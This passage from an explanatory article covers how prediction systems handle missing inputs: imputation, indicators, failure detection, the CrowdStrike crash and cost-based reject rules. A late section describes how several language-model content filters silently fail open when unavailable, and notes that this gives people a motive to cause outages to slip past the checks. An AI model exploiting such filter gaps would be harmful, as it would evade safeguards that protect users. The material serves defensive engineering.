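The program has to calculate the scores for both possible inputs and then average them. Filling in a default takes the least computation, but even the average input gives the wrong prediction here. A logistic regression's score doesn't rise in a straight line with its input, so the score of the average input differs from the average of the scores.

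Default values can work well if the model was trained on data that included them. Catoire and colleagues describe a 2021 theorem about filling in missing values and then training a sufficiently flexible model on the result. With enough data, this gives the best conditional prediction for almost any filling rule, including a constant, because a flexible model can usually distinguish filled-in records from the rest. For example, no living patient has a blood pressure of 0, so if a program writes 0 for a missing reading, the model can learn that 0 means the reading is missing. It can't learn this from a yes-or-no field such as a watch-list hit, where a filled-in 0 looks the same as the genuine 0 that most payments have.

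Imputation in the fuller sense estimates the missing value from the observed ones. The program may make one estimate, or it may use multiple imputation, which draws several plausible values and averages the results. If it draws "hit" for 4.7% of flagged payments and "no hit" for the rest, then scores each version, the average score approaches 7.5%. Multiple imputation applies the averaging rule by sampling, so it also gives the wrong answer when the gap is informative. The bank also has to keep the model that makes the estimates running alongside the classifier.

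An accurate estimate of the missing value can still lead to a poor prediction. "No hit" is the best single guess for a flagged payment and is right 95% of the time, yet it produces a score less than half the correct one. In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) found that methods that reconstructed missing values more accurately tended to classify better, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, and it was 0.16 when the test data were complete.

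The main experiments tested missingness shift, in which the gaps in the training data differ from those in the test data. They used 36 complete datasets with values removed artificially, and compared five ordinary imputation methods with a "task-aware" one, which learns the filled-in values together with the classifier so that they help it classify. When the proportion of missing data differed between training and testing, the ordinary methods kept 69% to 70% of the accuracy achievable with complete data, and the task-aware method kept 82%.

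The task-aware method's advantage depended on the size and type of the change in missing data. When the share of missing data rose from 30% in training to 50% in testing, the method beat the best ordinary one by 14 percentage points of accuracy on average, but when the share rose from 10% to 30%, it lost by 1.5 points. It gained 15 to 18 points when the test data switched to missing not at random, and lost one to three points when they switched to missing at random. When training and testing had the same kind of gaps, it kept 89.3% of the complete-data accuracy, compared with 89.0% for filling in each column's average.

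Salvador and colleagues compared imputation methods only with each other, not with a classifier that receives a marker for each missing value. Their results therefore don't show whether a bank would do just as well by adding these markers, which is simpler.

### Telling the model what is missing

A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. With one for the watch list, the model can distinguish three states instead of two (hit, no hit and no answer) and learn a separate risk for each. Decision trees can do the same by treating "missing" as one more category.

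Catoire and colleagues tested indicators in simulations with two inputs, one of which was sometimes missing. They simulated five reasons for the gaps and varied the share of missing values from 0 to 70%. Multiple imputation came very close to the best achievable error in all five cases when it included indicators, but only in the two cases with uninformative gaps when it didn't. Each test set had the same kind of gaps as its training set, so these results apply to normal operation, not to an outage.

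Indicators have two weaknesses in an outage. If the source never failed during training, the indicator was always 0, so the model could not learn what a 1 means. The score then depends on whatever value the program fills in. If the source did fail, the model may have learned from gaps with a different cause, as with the blood test and the slow comparisons. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the same criticism of earlier methods. Their models learn the pattern of gaps in the training data and "can hardly generalize" when that pattern changes.

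Using a different code for each cause of a missing input would help. "The doctor ordered no test" and "the laboratory link is down" require different predictions, and a model can't distinguish them if both arrive as a blank.

### A separate model for each pattern

A designer can also train one model for each combination of available inputs. The bank would have one model for payments with both inputs and another for payments with only the flag. Catoire and colleagues call these models pattern sub-models. In their simulations, pattern sub-models also came very close to the best achievable error in all five settings.

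The main obstacle to training a separate model for each pattern of missing sources is the number of patterns. Ten sources that can each be present or missing give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and 20 sources give more than a million. Most patterns will have few training cases or none, and a model trained on a handful of cases is unreliable. A bank of models doesn't have to cover every pattern. It can start with the sources that fail most often and the groups of sources that fail together.

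The choice of training cases also matters. A strict sub-model for "flag only" learns from past payments whose lookup failed. A looser version learns from every past payment with a flag value and ignores the watch-list column, so it has far more data and can cover patterns of missing inputs that have never occurred. In the example it gives 7.5%, which is right when the whole list goes down but wrong for the slow comparisons, where the right answer is 34%. Catoire and colleagues found that such looser models did well when the gaps were uninformative but could miss both the conditional and the unconditional target when the gaps were informative.

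The looser version seems better for sudden outages, because a failed server usually affects good and bad payments alike, and the bank's few past timeouts may have had quite different causes.

### Training with artificial gaps

A designer can train one model on data with some inputs removed at random, instead of maintaining many models. If the program deletes a tenth of the watch-list results and marks them as missing, the model learns to estimate risk when a result is missing at random. For a flagged payment, its estimate is 7.5%.

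The marks are essential. If the program replaces half of the results with 0 and leaves no mark, the zeros for flagged payments include all 1,020 genuine non-hits and about 25 hidden hits. The model learns a risk of 5.4% for this mixture, which is too high when the search found nothing and too low when the list is down.

*Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (Kouw, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2015) describes an early method of this kind. The method estimates how much less often each input is non-zero in use than in training, then trains a linear classifier to do well on average when inputs are deleted at those rates. The classifier learns to put less weight on inputs that will often be absent. The researchers evaluated the method on six public datasets, training on the complete records and testing on the incomplete ones, with zeros in place of missing values.

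On heart-disease data, the error rate fell from 33.8% for ordinary logistic regression to 20.3%, close to the 17.7% of a classifier trained on labelled test data. The test was hard because only 89 of the 704 records were complete. Gains on other data were uneven. On mammography data, one version of the method reduced the error from 46.2% to 43.1%, and the other did not reduce it. On car data, the error fell from 93.5% to 84.8%, still far above the 37.1% of a classifier trained on labelled test data.

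Kouw and colleagues had the incomplete test records (without their labels) during training, so they could estimate the deletion rates. A bank preparing for its first watch-list outage has no such records and must guess the rates. *MIRRAMS* (2025), which trains models for unknown patterns of missing data, warns that simulating deletions at a poorly chosen rate can harm performance. It can also be unrealistic to simulate deletions independently. If the watch list and the customer history share a server, they will fail together, and a model trained only on separate failures may handle the combination badly.

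### Relying less on fragile inputs

A model that doesn't use an input can't suffer when it disappears. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models to need missing values as rarely as possible. They define a model's reliance, ρ, as the share of cases in which it uses at least one missing value, and they minimise

average prediction error + α · ρ,

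where a larger α makes the model avoid missing values more strongly.

One example is a decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree begins with the size of a brain region on an MRI scan, which is missing for 77% of patients. The new tree begins with a short memory and thinking test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, who have usually had a scan. It never needs a missing value, and its AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

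The results on real datasets were mostly good. For patients with suspected dementia, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) used missing values in 66% of cases. The new version used them in 3%, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.780 compared with 0.750. Linear models lost more predictive performance because they use the same inputs for everyone and can avoid a missing one only by dropping it for everyone. On credit data, a linear model's reliance on missing values fell from 75% to 6%, and its AUROC fell from 0.791 to 0.758. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 5% of the best AUROC in return for lower reliance.

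This method suits inputs that are often missing for a regular reason, such as scans that doctors order only for some patients. It offers little protection against a rare outage. If the watch list was available for 99.9% of queries during training, the penalty for using it is tiny, and the model will depend on it heavily. Stempfle and colleagues prove that when gaps are completely random, a model can reduce its reliance on an input only by using it for fewer cases. They warn that performance may drop if the pattern of gaps changes after training.

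They suggest an untested addition that would help in an outage. When a decision tree reaches a question about a missing value, it could stop and return the answer for that point. In the watch-list example, if the list is unavailable after the tree has checked the flag, the tree would stop at "flagged" and return the average risk there, 7.5%.

### Preparing for the worst gap

All of these methods are designed to do well on average, but they can still make serious errors in individual cases. About 50 of the 1,070 flagged payments would have had a hit and a risk of 96%, but during an outage they get the same 7.5% as the others. Liu, Zachariah and Stoica (2019) show in *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* that linear predictors chosen to minimize average squared error make large errors when the missing input had an extreme value. They propose a predictor designed to be robust in those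 cases.

A stricter approach, which goes back to Globerson and Roweis (2006), prepares for the most damaging deletion. The designer picks a number K and trains the model to minimise its error when, for each training case, an opponent removes the K inputs whose loss hurts most:

minimise over f: Σᵢ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with the inputs in S removed)), where the maximum is over all sets S of at most K inputs.

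Here f is the model, xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and outcome of case i, and L measures the error.

This spreads the weight over several inputs. Suppose a linear model holds any payment that scores 4 or more, and a bad payment shows three warning signs. With weights of 6, 1 and 1, the payment scores 8, but if the strongest input is missing the score falls to 2 and the payment goes through. With weights of 3, 3 and 3, the score falls only from 9 to 6 when an input is missing, so the model still holds the payment.

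This is useful when somebody might disable a source deliberately, or when nobody knows which one will fail. However, the model must give less weight to a strong input such as the watch list, even on days when it works. The method also produces a verdict that holds up when an input is deleted, rather than a correct probability, so it wouldn't give the bank its 7.5%.

### Testing with realistic gaps

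Whichever method a designer chooses, the gaps in the test data should resemble the ones that will occur in use. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when they don't. The researchers removed between 5% and 30% of the values from 64 time-series datasets, either as scattered points or as one continuous block, and filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring values. They then chose the best of three classifiers on validation data with one kind of gap, and tested it on data with the same kind or the other.

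Choosing a method by its results on the wrong kind of gap lowered balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers, averaged over the categories) by 1.14 percentage points. The loss was about zero with 5% of values missing and 2.46 points with 30% missing. It came mainly from choosing a method on blocks of missing values and then using it on scattered missing points. In the reverse case, the loss was 0.44 points and could have been due to chance.

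The opposite direction, choosing a classifier on scattered gaps and testing it on blocks, resembles an outage. The small loss there is reassuring only about the choice of classifier. The classifiers chosen on scattered gaps averaged 79.4% accuracy on tests with scattered gaps and 67.4% on tests with blocks, even though the same number of values was missing. A designer who tests only with scattered gaps may pick a reasonable model but overestimate its accuracy in an outage by 12 points.

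*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of models that adapt to their circumstances, recommends training under one pattern of missing data, testing under another, and reporting results for each pattern separately, including the worst. For the watch list, a bank could take several past hours whose outcomes it now knows, remove every lookup result and score the payments again. If the scores for flagged payments imply 34 bad payments an hour and the records show 80, the program is still treating "no answer" as "no hit".

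## How can a system tell that an input has failed?

A bank's program can apply the right method for a missing watch-list result only if it detects that the result is missing. Every check compares what arrived with some expectation, which may come from the source's own report, from past data or from a second source. The simplest checks read a status field, while the most demanding run statistical tests on thousands of inputs. Much of the effort in running those tests is the time engineers spend investigating the alarms.

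### Status codes and format rules

Many sources send a status code with each reply, so the first check is to read it. The program should store the code in its own field, so that a timeout can't be mistaken for "no match". Spamhaus had to put its error codes in the same place as its answers, and some mail servers treated the errors as listings. A status code reveals only failures that the source's software has detected. For example, if somebody loads an empty watch list, every search completes successfully and finds no matches.

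A system can also check an input against format and range rules. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argued that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from better training. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the Zinkevich team's design for Google's systems, which compares each record with a schema. The schema lists each field's type and loose limits on its values, such as no negative ages.

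A schema catches text in a number field or a date in the wrong order, but it misses wrong values that look reasonable. Suppose a hospital's program accepts adult weights from 30 to 250 kilograms. If a nurse enters pounds by mistake, the program rejects the entry for a 120-kilogram patient, which appears as 264, but accepts the entry for a 70-kilogram patient, which appears as 154. Narrower limits would catch more mistakes but also reject more correct weights.

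Rules also go out of date. *Automatic String Data Validation with Pattern Discovery* (2024) reports that incorrect data had often crashed services on a platform at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, and that engineers had to rewrite their rules by hand whenever a format changed. Its software learns the rules from data instead. *Auto-Validate* (2021) also describes software that learns rules from data. In tests on data from Microsoft, the software learned a rule from the first 10% of a column's values and applied it to the rest. If the rule raised a false alarm, the researchers gave it no credit for any errors it caught in that column.

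Engineers at Meta already used schemas and similar rules when Shankar and colleagues began their work, but these didn't reliably catch the faults that damaged Meta's models.

### Counts and null rates

Counting hits can reveal when a program is recording timed-out watch-list searches as "no hit". A single "no hit" is not suspicious, but the bank in the watch-list example normally gets about 80 hits an hour, or about eight every six minutes. If the searches are working, the chance of getting none in six minutes is about 1 in 3,000. A partial failure is harder to detect this way. If a tenth of the searches time out, the hourly count falls from about 80 to 72, which is within normal variation.

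Programmers call a blank value "null", and a rise in the share of nulls is one of the most common signs of a broken source. Suppose that a field is normally null in 1% of payments. It then fails completely for one country, which supplies 0.5% of the traffic. The overall null rate becomes

0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 100% ≈ 1.5%.

The bank collects a sample of 1,000 payments every six minutes. A sample normally contains about 10 nulls and now contains about 15. The standard deviation, which measures typical chance variation, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1, so the increase is only about 1.6 standard deviations. An alarm that sounded at 15 or more nulls would also sound for about one normal sample in twelve, or nearly once an hour.

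The null rate in the affected country is 100%, so all of the roughly five payments from there in the sample are null. If nulls occur independently, the chance of five nulls out of five on a normal day is 1 in 10 billion.

Collecting more data can also reveal the fault if the normal rate is always exactly 1%. Over an hour's 10,000 payments, the rise in the overall rate is then about five standard deviations. But if the normal rate moves between 0.7% and 1.5% over the day, the overall rate can't reveal the fault at any sample size.

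The bank should therefore monitor each country separately, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose it has 200 countries of equal size and watches 50 fields, so it makes 10,000 checks every six minutes. An alarm that requires the field to be null in all five payments will almost never be false. But if the field fails for only half of a country's payments, this alarm will sound in only about 3% of samples. An alarm that requires at least two nulls out of five will sound in about 82% of them, but it will also produce about ten false alarms every six minutes across the bank. Requiring two such samples in a row reduces the false alarms to about one every ten hours but delays detection by at least six minutes. Real nulls tend to come in clusters, for example when one customer sends several payments, so the actual number of false alarms would be higher.

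The engineers must also choose the right segments. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a new release of the Facebook app in which the sound doesn't work. The fault corrupts inputs only for people who have updated the app, so the null rate for each country might look almost normal, while the rate for each app version would show the problem.

Meta's engineers set alerts to notify the engineer on duty when the share of non-null values in any feature fell by more than 30%. So many were false alarms that the engineers silenced the alerts. Some tried to adjust the threshold by hand, which helped but took a lot of work, and eventually they abandoned the method. Many of the alerts may have correctly identified broken features. With tens of thousands of features, some are broken at almost any time, and a model's accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant one fails.

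### Timestamps and heartbeats

Old data passes all the checks described so far because it was correct once. To catch it, a program needs a timestamp for each value. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, suggest recording the age of a stored snapshot, such as last night's totals of each customer's activity. For a running total, they suggest recording the lag, which is how far the total is behind the latest events. A fraud screen could then reject a transaction count that is more than an hour behind.

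The timestamp must show when the data itself was last updated. If a nightly job copies an old file and marks the copy with today's date, the old data looks fresh. Timestamps also can't show why a source has sent nothing new. A list of stolen cards may have no new entries for an hour because nobody reported a theft or because the feed has stopped. A heartbeat, a short message that the source sends at regular intervals even when it has no new data, helps distinguish the two. But it proves only that the program sending it is running, and the separate program that updates the list may have crashed.

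### Test cases with known answers

The bank can add a fictional customer to its watch list and search for that name every minute. If the search finds nothing, part of the route between the program and the list has failed. This catches both the empty list and the timeout recorded as a zero. Wright discovered the amiodarone fault in a similar way, when the reminder failed to appear for test patients. However, a test covers only the route its own case takes, so a test patient with the old drug code would still have triggered the reminder.

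Poorly chosen test cases contributed to a much larger failure in July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software includes a "sensor", a program on each customer's computer that compares the machine's activity with rules for recognising attacks. These rules are separate from the product's machine-learning models, but they also sort activity into categories. On 19 July, a new file of rules made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines and affected about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

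CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule the company introduced in February. A definitions file specified 21 input fields for these rules, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Every rule in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard, and they worked.

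One of the new rules in July required a particular value in the 21st field. Before release, CrowdStrike checked the file with a program called the Content Validator, which took the number of fields from the definitions file. The definition allowed 21 fields, so the rule passed. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

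The validator could detect a rule that disagreed with the definition. In this case they agreed, and both disagreed with the code that supplied the data. Checking the file more carefully against the same definition would not have helped, but counting the values that the code supplied would have. CrowdStrike has since added that count, both when it builds the sensor and when the sensor runs. It also tests every field without a wildcard and releases new rules to successively larger groups of machines. The gradual release is particularly useful because it can limit the damage from a fault that nobody has thought of. (Cloudflare's oversized feature file crashed its new proxy sixteen months later, in a broadly similar way.)

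Preventing the crash isn't enough. If the sensor had treated the missing value as "no match", the rule would never have detected an attack, and probably nobody would have noticed.

Models that retrain automatically can have the same weakness. Engineers usually test a new version on recent cases held back from training. Shankar and colleagues point out that if a fault has corrupted the recent data, it has probably corrupted the held-back cases too, so a bad model passes the test. Once engineers repair the fault, predictions can get worse again, because the model has learned from the corrupted inputs.

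### Comparing two sources

A second source can reveal a wrong value in an ordinary case, even when the value is well formed. If a patient's weight is recorded as 154 today and was recorded as 70 last month, a program can flag the difference even though each number is plausible. Finding out which number is wrong takes a third source or a person. The operator must either pay for a second lookup on every case or check only a sample.

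Comparing sources works only if they fail independently. Suppose two credit bureaus each give a wrong answer 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. If half of each bureau's errors come from a supplier they share, both are wrong in about 0.5% of cases, fifty times as often. They may also give the same wrong answer in those cases, and then comparing them would not reveal the error.

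Leest and colleagues describe a cheaper comparison that needs no second supplier. The program stores each raw input with the value it calculated from it, such as a payment method's ID number with the type of payment, so engineers can check whether the same input still produces the same result. If the hospital in Boston had recorded each drug's name with its code, engineers could have seen in November 2009 that "amiodarone" had started to produce 7099 instead of 40. This check detects changes but can't show whether they are errors, and in that case the new code was correct.

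### Statistical tests on inputs and scores

Most of the checks above require somebody to anticipate the fault. A statistical test is more general, because it measures whether recent cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution as earlier ones. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For an input x, let F(x) be the share of earlier cases with a value of x or less, and G(x) the same share among recent cases. The test uses the largest gap between them:

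D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

If D is larger than chance would normally produce, the input has probably changed. A monitor that tests 20,000 inputs at the usual 5% level will flag about 1,000 of them even when none have changed. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, removes most of these false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods of this kind on a set of handwritten digits and a set of small photographs. They altered the test sets in various ways, such as adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing some from one category. They also varied the strength of the alteration and the share of images it affected.

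The best method overall ran the classifier on the images and tested its output scores, one category at a time. With 1,000 images, it detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 54% for the same test on the raw pixels. Its success depended heavily on the share of images affected.

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
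| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The size of the shift mattered even more. With 1,000 images, the method detected 96% of large shifts and 40% of small ones. It also detected only 40% of the shifts made by removing images from one category, which is perhaps the test closest to a feed that loses one group's records.

Scores can reveal a fault that tests on each input miss, as the watch-list example shows. Suppose a fault attaches each watch-list result to a random payment. The bank still gets about 80 hits and 1,070 behaviour flags an hour, so tests on each input find nothing. But hits now coincide with flags only by chance, so the number of payments with both, which score 96%, falls from 50 an hour to about 9. Checking the overall distribution of scores would still miss a fault that moves scores between payments without changing that distribution.

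A statistical test can also detect harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the original training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as equivalent. The sixes leaned slightly to the right in one set, but the classifier still worked on both.

Shankar and colleagues had more trouble with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at Meta. Their version compared each day's data with the average of the previous seven days and took the largest difference at any of 99 percentiles, so extreme values in 1% of the records could trigger an alert even when the model's accuracy hardly changed. Tests that added up the differences worked better. These findings are consistent with the results on images, because Rabanser and colleagues tested a handful of scores and counted the detection of any shift as a success, while Meta's engineers had tens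 of thousands of inputs and wanted alerts only for faults that made predictions worse.

Shankar and colleagues built a method called GATE for this purpose. Each day it calculates six statistics for every input, including the share of non-null values, the average and the number of different values. It then expresses each statistic as

z = (today's value − average of the previous seven days) / standard deviation over those days.

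GATE groups inputs that usually move together and averages the z values within each group, so that one fault in 50 related columns doesn't count 50 times. It then compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alert if even those are very different. Because GATE keeps a separate summary of each day, it can compare a Sunday with earlier Sundays instead of treating every weekend as a fault.

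In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), the published version of this work, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues tested GATE on two recommendation systems, each with a month of data and at least 20,000 inputs. They set every method's threshold to catch 90% of bad days and measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. GATE's precision averaged 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first system and 1.3 times on the second.

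The evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. Depending on the definition, 17% to 33% of days on the first system were bad, which is only about five to ten days. On the second system the share was 44% to 59%, so an alarm that sounded every day would have been right about half the time. A day could also count as bad because clicks fell sharply, which can happen when every input is correct. The researchers set the thresholds knowing which days were bad, while an engineer must choose one in advance.

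### Measuring how much a fault matters

After a correct alarm, an engineer still doesn't know how much the fault harms the verdicts, and the true outcomes may not arrive for months. Leest and colleagues estimate the harm by reproducing the fault on older cases whose outcomes are already known. If customers' ages are now missing from 60% of records, their program removes the age from 60% of the old records and fills the gaps the way the live system does. It then runs the model and compares the model's predictions with the known outcomes. The program can also replace current activity totals with older ones, cut off the latest events to imitate a delay, or apply a changed code to old data.

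Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If a lookup fails and the program records zero listening for many subscribers, they look like people who have lost interest, but they're no more likely to leave than before. If people really are listening less, more of them will leave. Subscribers may have changed at the same time as the data, so the method gives more weight to old cases that resemble current subscribers, judging resemblance only by inputs that the fault hasn't affected.

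The researchers added faults to public datasets and compared the model's estimated performance with its real performance. When inputs were missing in the streaming data, assuming that nothing had changed gave accuracy estimates that were wrong by 13.5 percentage points on average. Reproducing only the fault reduced this error to 12.3 points, adjusting only for the change in customers reduced it to 4.5, and doing both reduced it to 3.0. The combined method was usually the best, but on loan data with missing inputs, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real cases that the model finds).

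Earlier researchers mostly tested models against faults listed in advance. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce faults that have already appeared in a working system, though an engineer could use the same steps before launch with assumed failure rates. Their main experiments assume somebody has correctly identified the fault, so the method depends on the simpler checks to find it first. When four faults occurred together, the estimates improved as the researchers told the program about more of them.

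To show how engineers might use the estimates, the researchers added five faults to twelve weeks of the streaming data, in which outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the lookup of customer profiles was failing for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have made little difference. Repairing a changed table of payment types would have helped most. The estimates didn't show a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left almost doubled. The researchers couldn't establish why it rose. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have identified fewer of the subscribers who were about to leave.

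## Should the system allow, block or refer the case?

With the watch list down, a flagged payment has a 7.5% chance of being bad. The right decision also depends on the cost of each mistake. A bank that loses a customer whenever it stops an honest payment should release more payments than a bank that faces a large fine for every bad payment it lets through.

Suppose a bad payment that gets through costs the bank 100, in whatever unit it likes, and wrongly blocking a good one costs 5. Referring a payment to a reviewer costs 4, and for now the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers make mistakes and run out of time. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the risk that a payment is bad, the expected cost of each choice is

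allow: 100p
block: 5(1 − p)
refer: 4.

The cheapest choice depends on which inputs the program has.

| Payment | Risk | Allow | Block | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, hit | 96% | 96 | 0.2 | 4 | Block |
| Flag, no hit | 3.1% | 3.1 | 4.8 | 4 | Allow |
| No flag, hit | 40% | 40 | 3.0 | 4 | Block |
| No flag, no hit | 0.09% | 0.09 | 5.0 | 4 | Allow |
| Flag, list down | 7.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 4 | Refer |
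| No flag, list down | 0.22% | 0.22 | 5.0 | 4 | Allow |

During the outage, the bank should therefore refer the flagged payments and release the others. The next table compares this policy with the alternatives over an hour of 10,000 payments.

| Policy | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| List working, cheapest choice for each payment | 4,100 |
| List down, refer flagged payments and release the rest | 6,300 |
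| List down, block flagged payments and release the rest | 6,950 |
| List down, record every timeout as "no hit" | 10,000 |
| List down, refer everything | 40,000 |
| List down, block everything | 49,500 |

The bank loses about 4,000 an hour to the 40 bad payments that aren't on the list, even when the list is working. An outage adds about 2,200 to that if the bank handles it well, 5,900 if the program treats timeouts as "no hit", and 45,400 if the program blocks everything.

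Many systems have one global switch that makes every case fail open or fail closed. In this example, failing open costs much less than failing closed, but both cost more than using the behaviour flag, which still works. A global switch is usually wrong because losing one source rarely makes all cases equally risky, and the remaining inputs can be used to identify the payments worth stopping.

### Chow's reject rule

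The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is an old one. C. K. Chow published a rule for it in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. In its simplest form, every error costs the same and every rejection costs the same. The machine should accept its most likely answer if the probability of that answer is at least

1 − (cost of a rejection / cost of an error),

and otherwise reject it. If misreading a digit costs 10 and asking a clerk costs 1, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

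The bank's two kinds of error have different costs, so it needs two thresholds. If a missed bad payment costs M, a wrongly blocked good one costs B and a review costs r, the bank should refer a payment when

r/M < p < 1 − r/B.

With the costs above, the bank should refer payments with a risk between 4% and 20%. This range shrinks as reviews get more expensive, and it disappears when the review cost r reaches MB/(M + B), or about 4.76. Above that cost, the bank should refer nothing, block payments with a risk above 4.8% and release the others.

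Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are right. A program that records the timeout as "no hit" gives a flagged payment a risk of 3.1%, which is below the 4% threshold, so it releases the payment. A reject option therefore offers little protection against silent failures. The risk also depends on why the search failed. If it timed out because the customer's name resembled an entry on the list, the risk was 34%, and blocking has a lower expected loss than referring.

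### When the costs are uncertain

No bank knows these costs exactly. The cost of a missed bad payment, set at 100 here, is probably the hardest to estimate because it has to cover refunds, fines and harm to victims. But if the other costs stay the same, referring flagged payments and releasing the rest remains the best policy as long as that cost is between about 54 and 1,790.

The choice between blocking and referring is much closer. If wrongly blocking a payment costs 4 instead of 5, blocking a flagged payment costs 3.7, which is less than a review. Blocking also costs less if reviewers miss more than about 8% of the bad payments they see. The bank normally refers no payments, so it may not have the staff to review 1,070 in an hour. Blocking them instead raises its hourly cost only from about 6,300 to 6,950.

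A bank without reviewers should block all payments, even unflagged ones, if missing a bad one costs more than about 2,230. The cost could plausibly be that high if the bank is screening against a sanctions list and a single missed payment can lead to a heavy fine.

If the list will probably come back soon, the bank can also hold a payment and search again. Flagged payments cost an average of 3.0 each when the list is working. Waiting is therefore better than a review that costs 4 if the delay costs less than 1 per payment.

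### What AI filters do by default

Developers who build products on language models often add filters, classifiers that check users' messages and the model's replies for harmful content. These filters can fail like any other upstream source, and by default several popular ones let content through when they do.

OpenAI's Guardrails library runs such checks around each call to a model. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* guide, if a check fails to run, the program by default continues and records that the check's "tripwire" was not triggered, just as it would if the check had run and found nothing. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" and the stricter setting, which raises an error, "fail-secure", although the two words are synonyms in one of Shirey's definitions. OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. Unlike an outage, that mistake doesn't go away by itself, so a developer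 who mistypes the name could launch a product whose filter never runs.

Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models it hosts also fails open, but it marks the reply. *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The reply has the usual success code, 200, and the usual reason for ending. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the content_filter_results field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for it. A prompt that the filter classifies as harmful produces an error with status code 400, so a program that checks only for that error will treat unfiltered replies as if they had passed the filter.

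The mark hasn't always been easy to find. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation, from October 2024, put the error in content_filter_result, without the final "s". An API response that a user posted in January 2024 in *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contained both fields, with the error in the singular one and nothing in the plural one. A program that checked only the plural field would have found no error. Most of the discussion was about why calls returned no content, though one person noticed that the message seemed to mean no filtering had taken place.

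Google treats outages and configuration mistakes differently. Its filter, Model Armor, can screen traffic to the Gemini models on its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that the platform skips the filter if it can't be reached, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google acknowledges that this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". In blocking mode, however, the platform reports missing permissions and exceeded quotas, and a request fails if it names a filter template that doesn't exist in the region. This division seems better than OpenAI's, because a developer can fix a wrong setting and an error message gives them a reason to.

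The same filter can fail closed when a developer calls it through different software. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models, rejects a request by default if Model Armor returns an error. It also blocks attachments that the filter can't scan. Developers have to check what each setting does, because its name can be misleading. In LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, the "fail_open" setting for Model Armor lets through replies that the filter has already flagged as unsafe.

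Either default can be right, depending on how much harm an unchecked reply could do. Failing open keeps the service running, and most replies are harmless. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, releasing it does 100 units of harm, and blocking a harmless one does 5. Releasing an unchecked reply then has an expected harm of 0.1, compared with about 5 for blocking it. But if the product is a homework helper for young children and a harmful reply does 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm of releasing an unchecked reply rises to 10, and blocking is better. A company that sells one filter to both kinds of customer can't choose a default that suits everyone.

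Failing open also gives people who want to avoid a check a reason to cause an outage. Failing closed can harm more people than the threat does. In the watch-list example, blocking everything stops 100 bad payments an hour, but also 9,900 good ones.

### Certificate checks in web browsers

Browser makers have struggled with this choice for decades. A website proves its identity with a certificate issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate, and browsers should then refuse it. The browser has to classify each certificate as valid or revoked, using the authority's records as its data source.

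Certificate authorities originally published complete lists of the certificates they had revoked, but these were too large for every browser to download each day. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard from 1999, lets a browser ask about one certificate at a time. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) recounts that browsers were slow to adopt it. The authorities therefore got little traffic and had little reason to invest in their servers, and when browsers did start using them, slow and failed responses were common.

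Browsers therefore needed a rule for what to do when a revocation check got no answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes two options: "hard fail" (failing closed), which treats the certificate as invalid, and "soft fail" (failing open), which treats it as valid. Mozilla said it aimed to use hard fail as far as possible, but soft fail became the norm.

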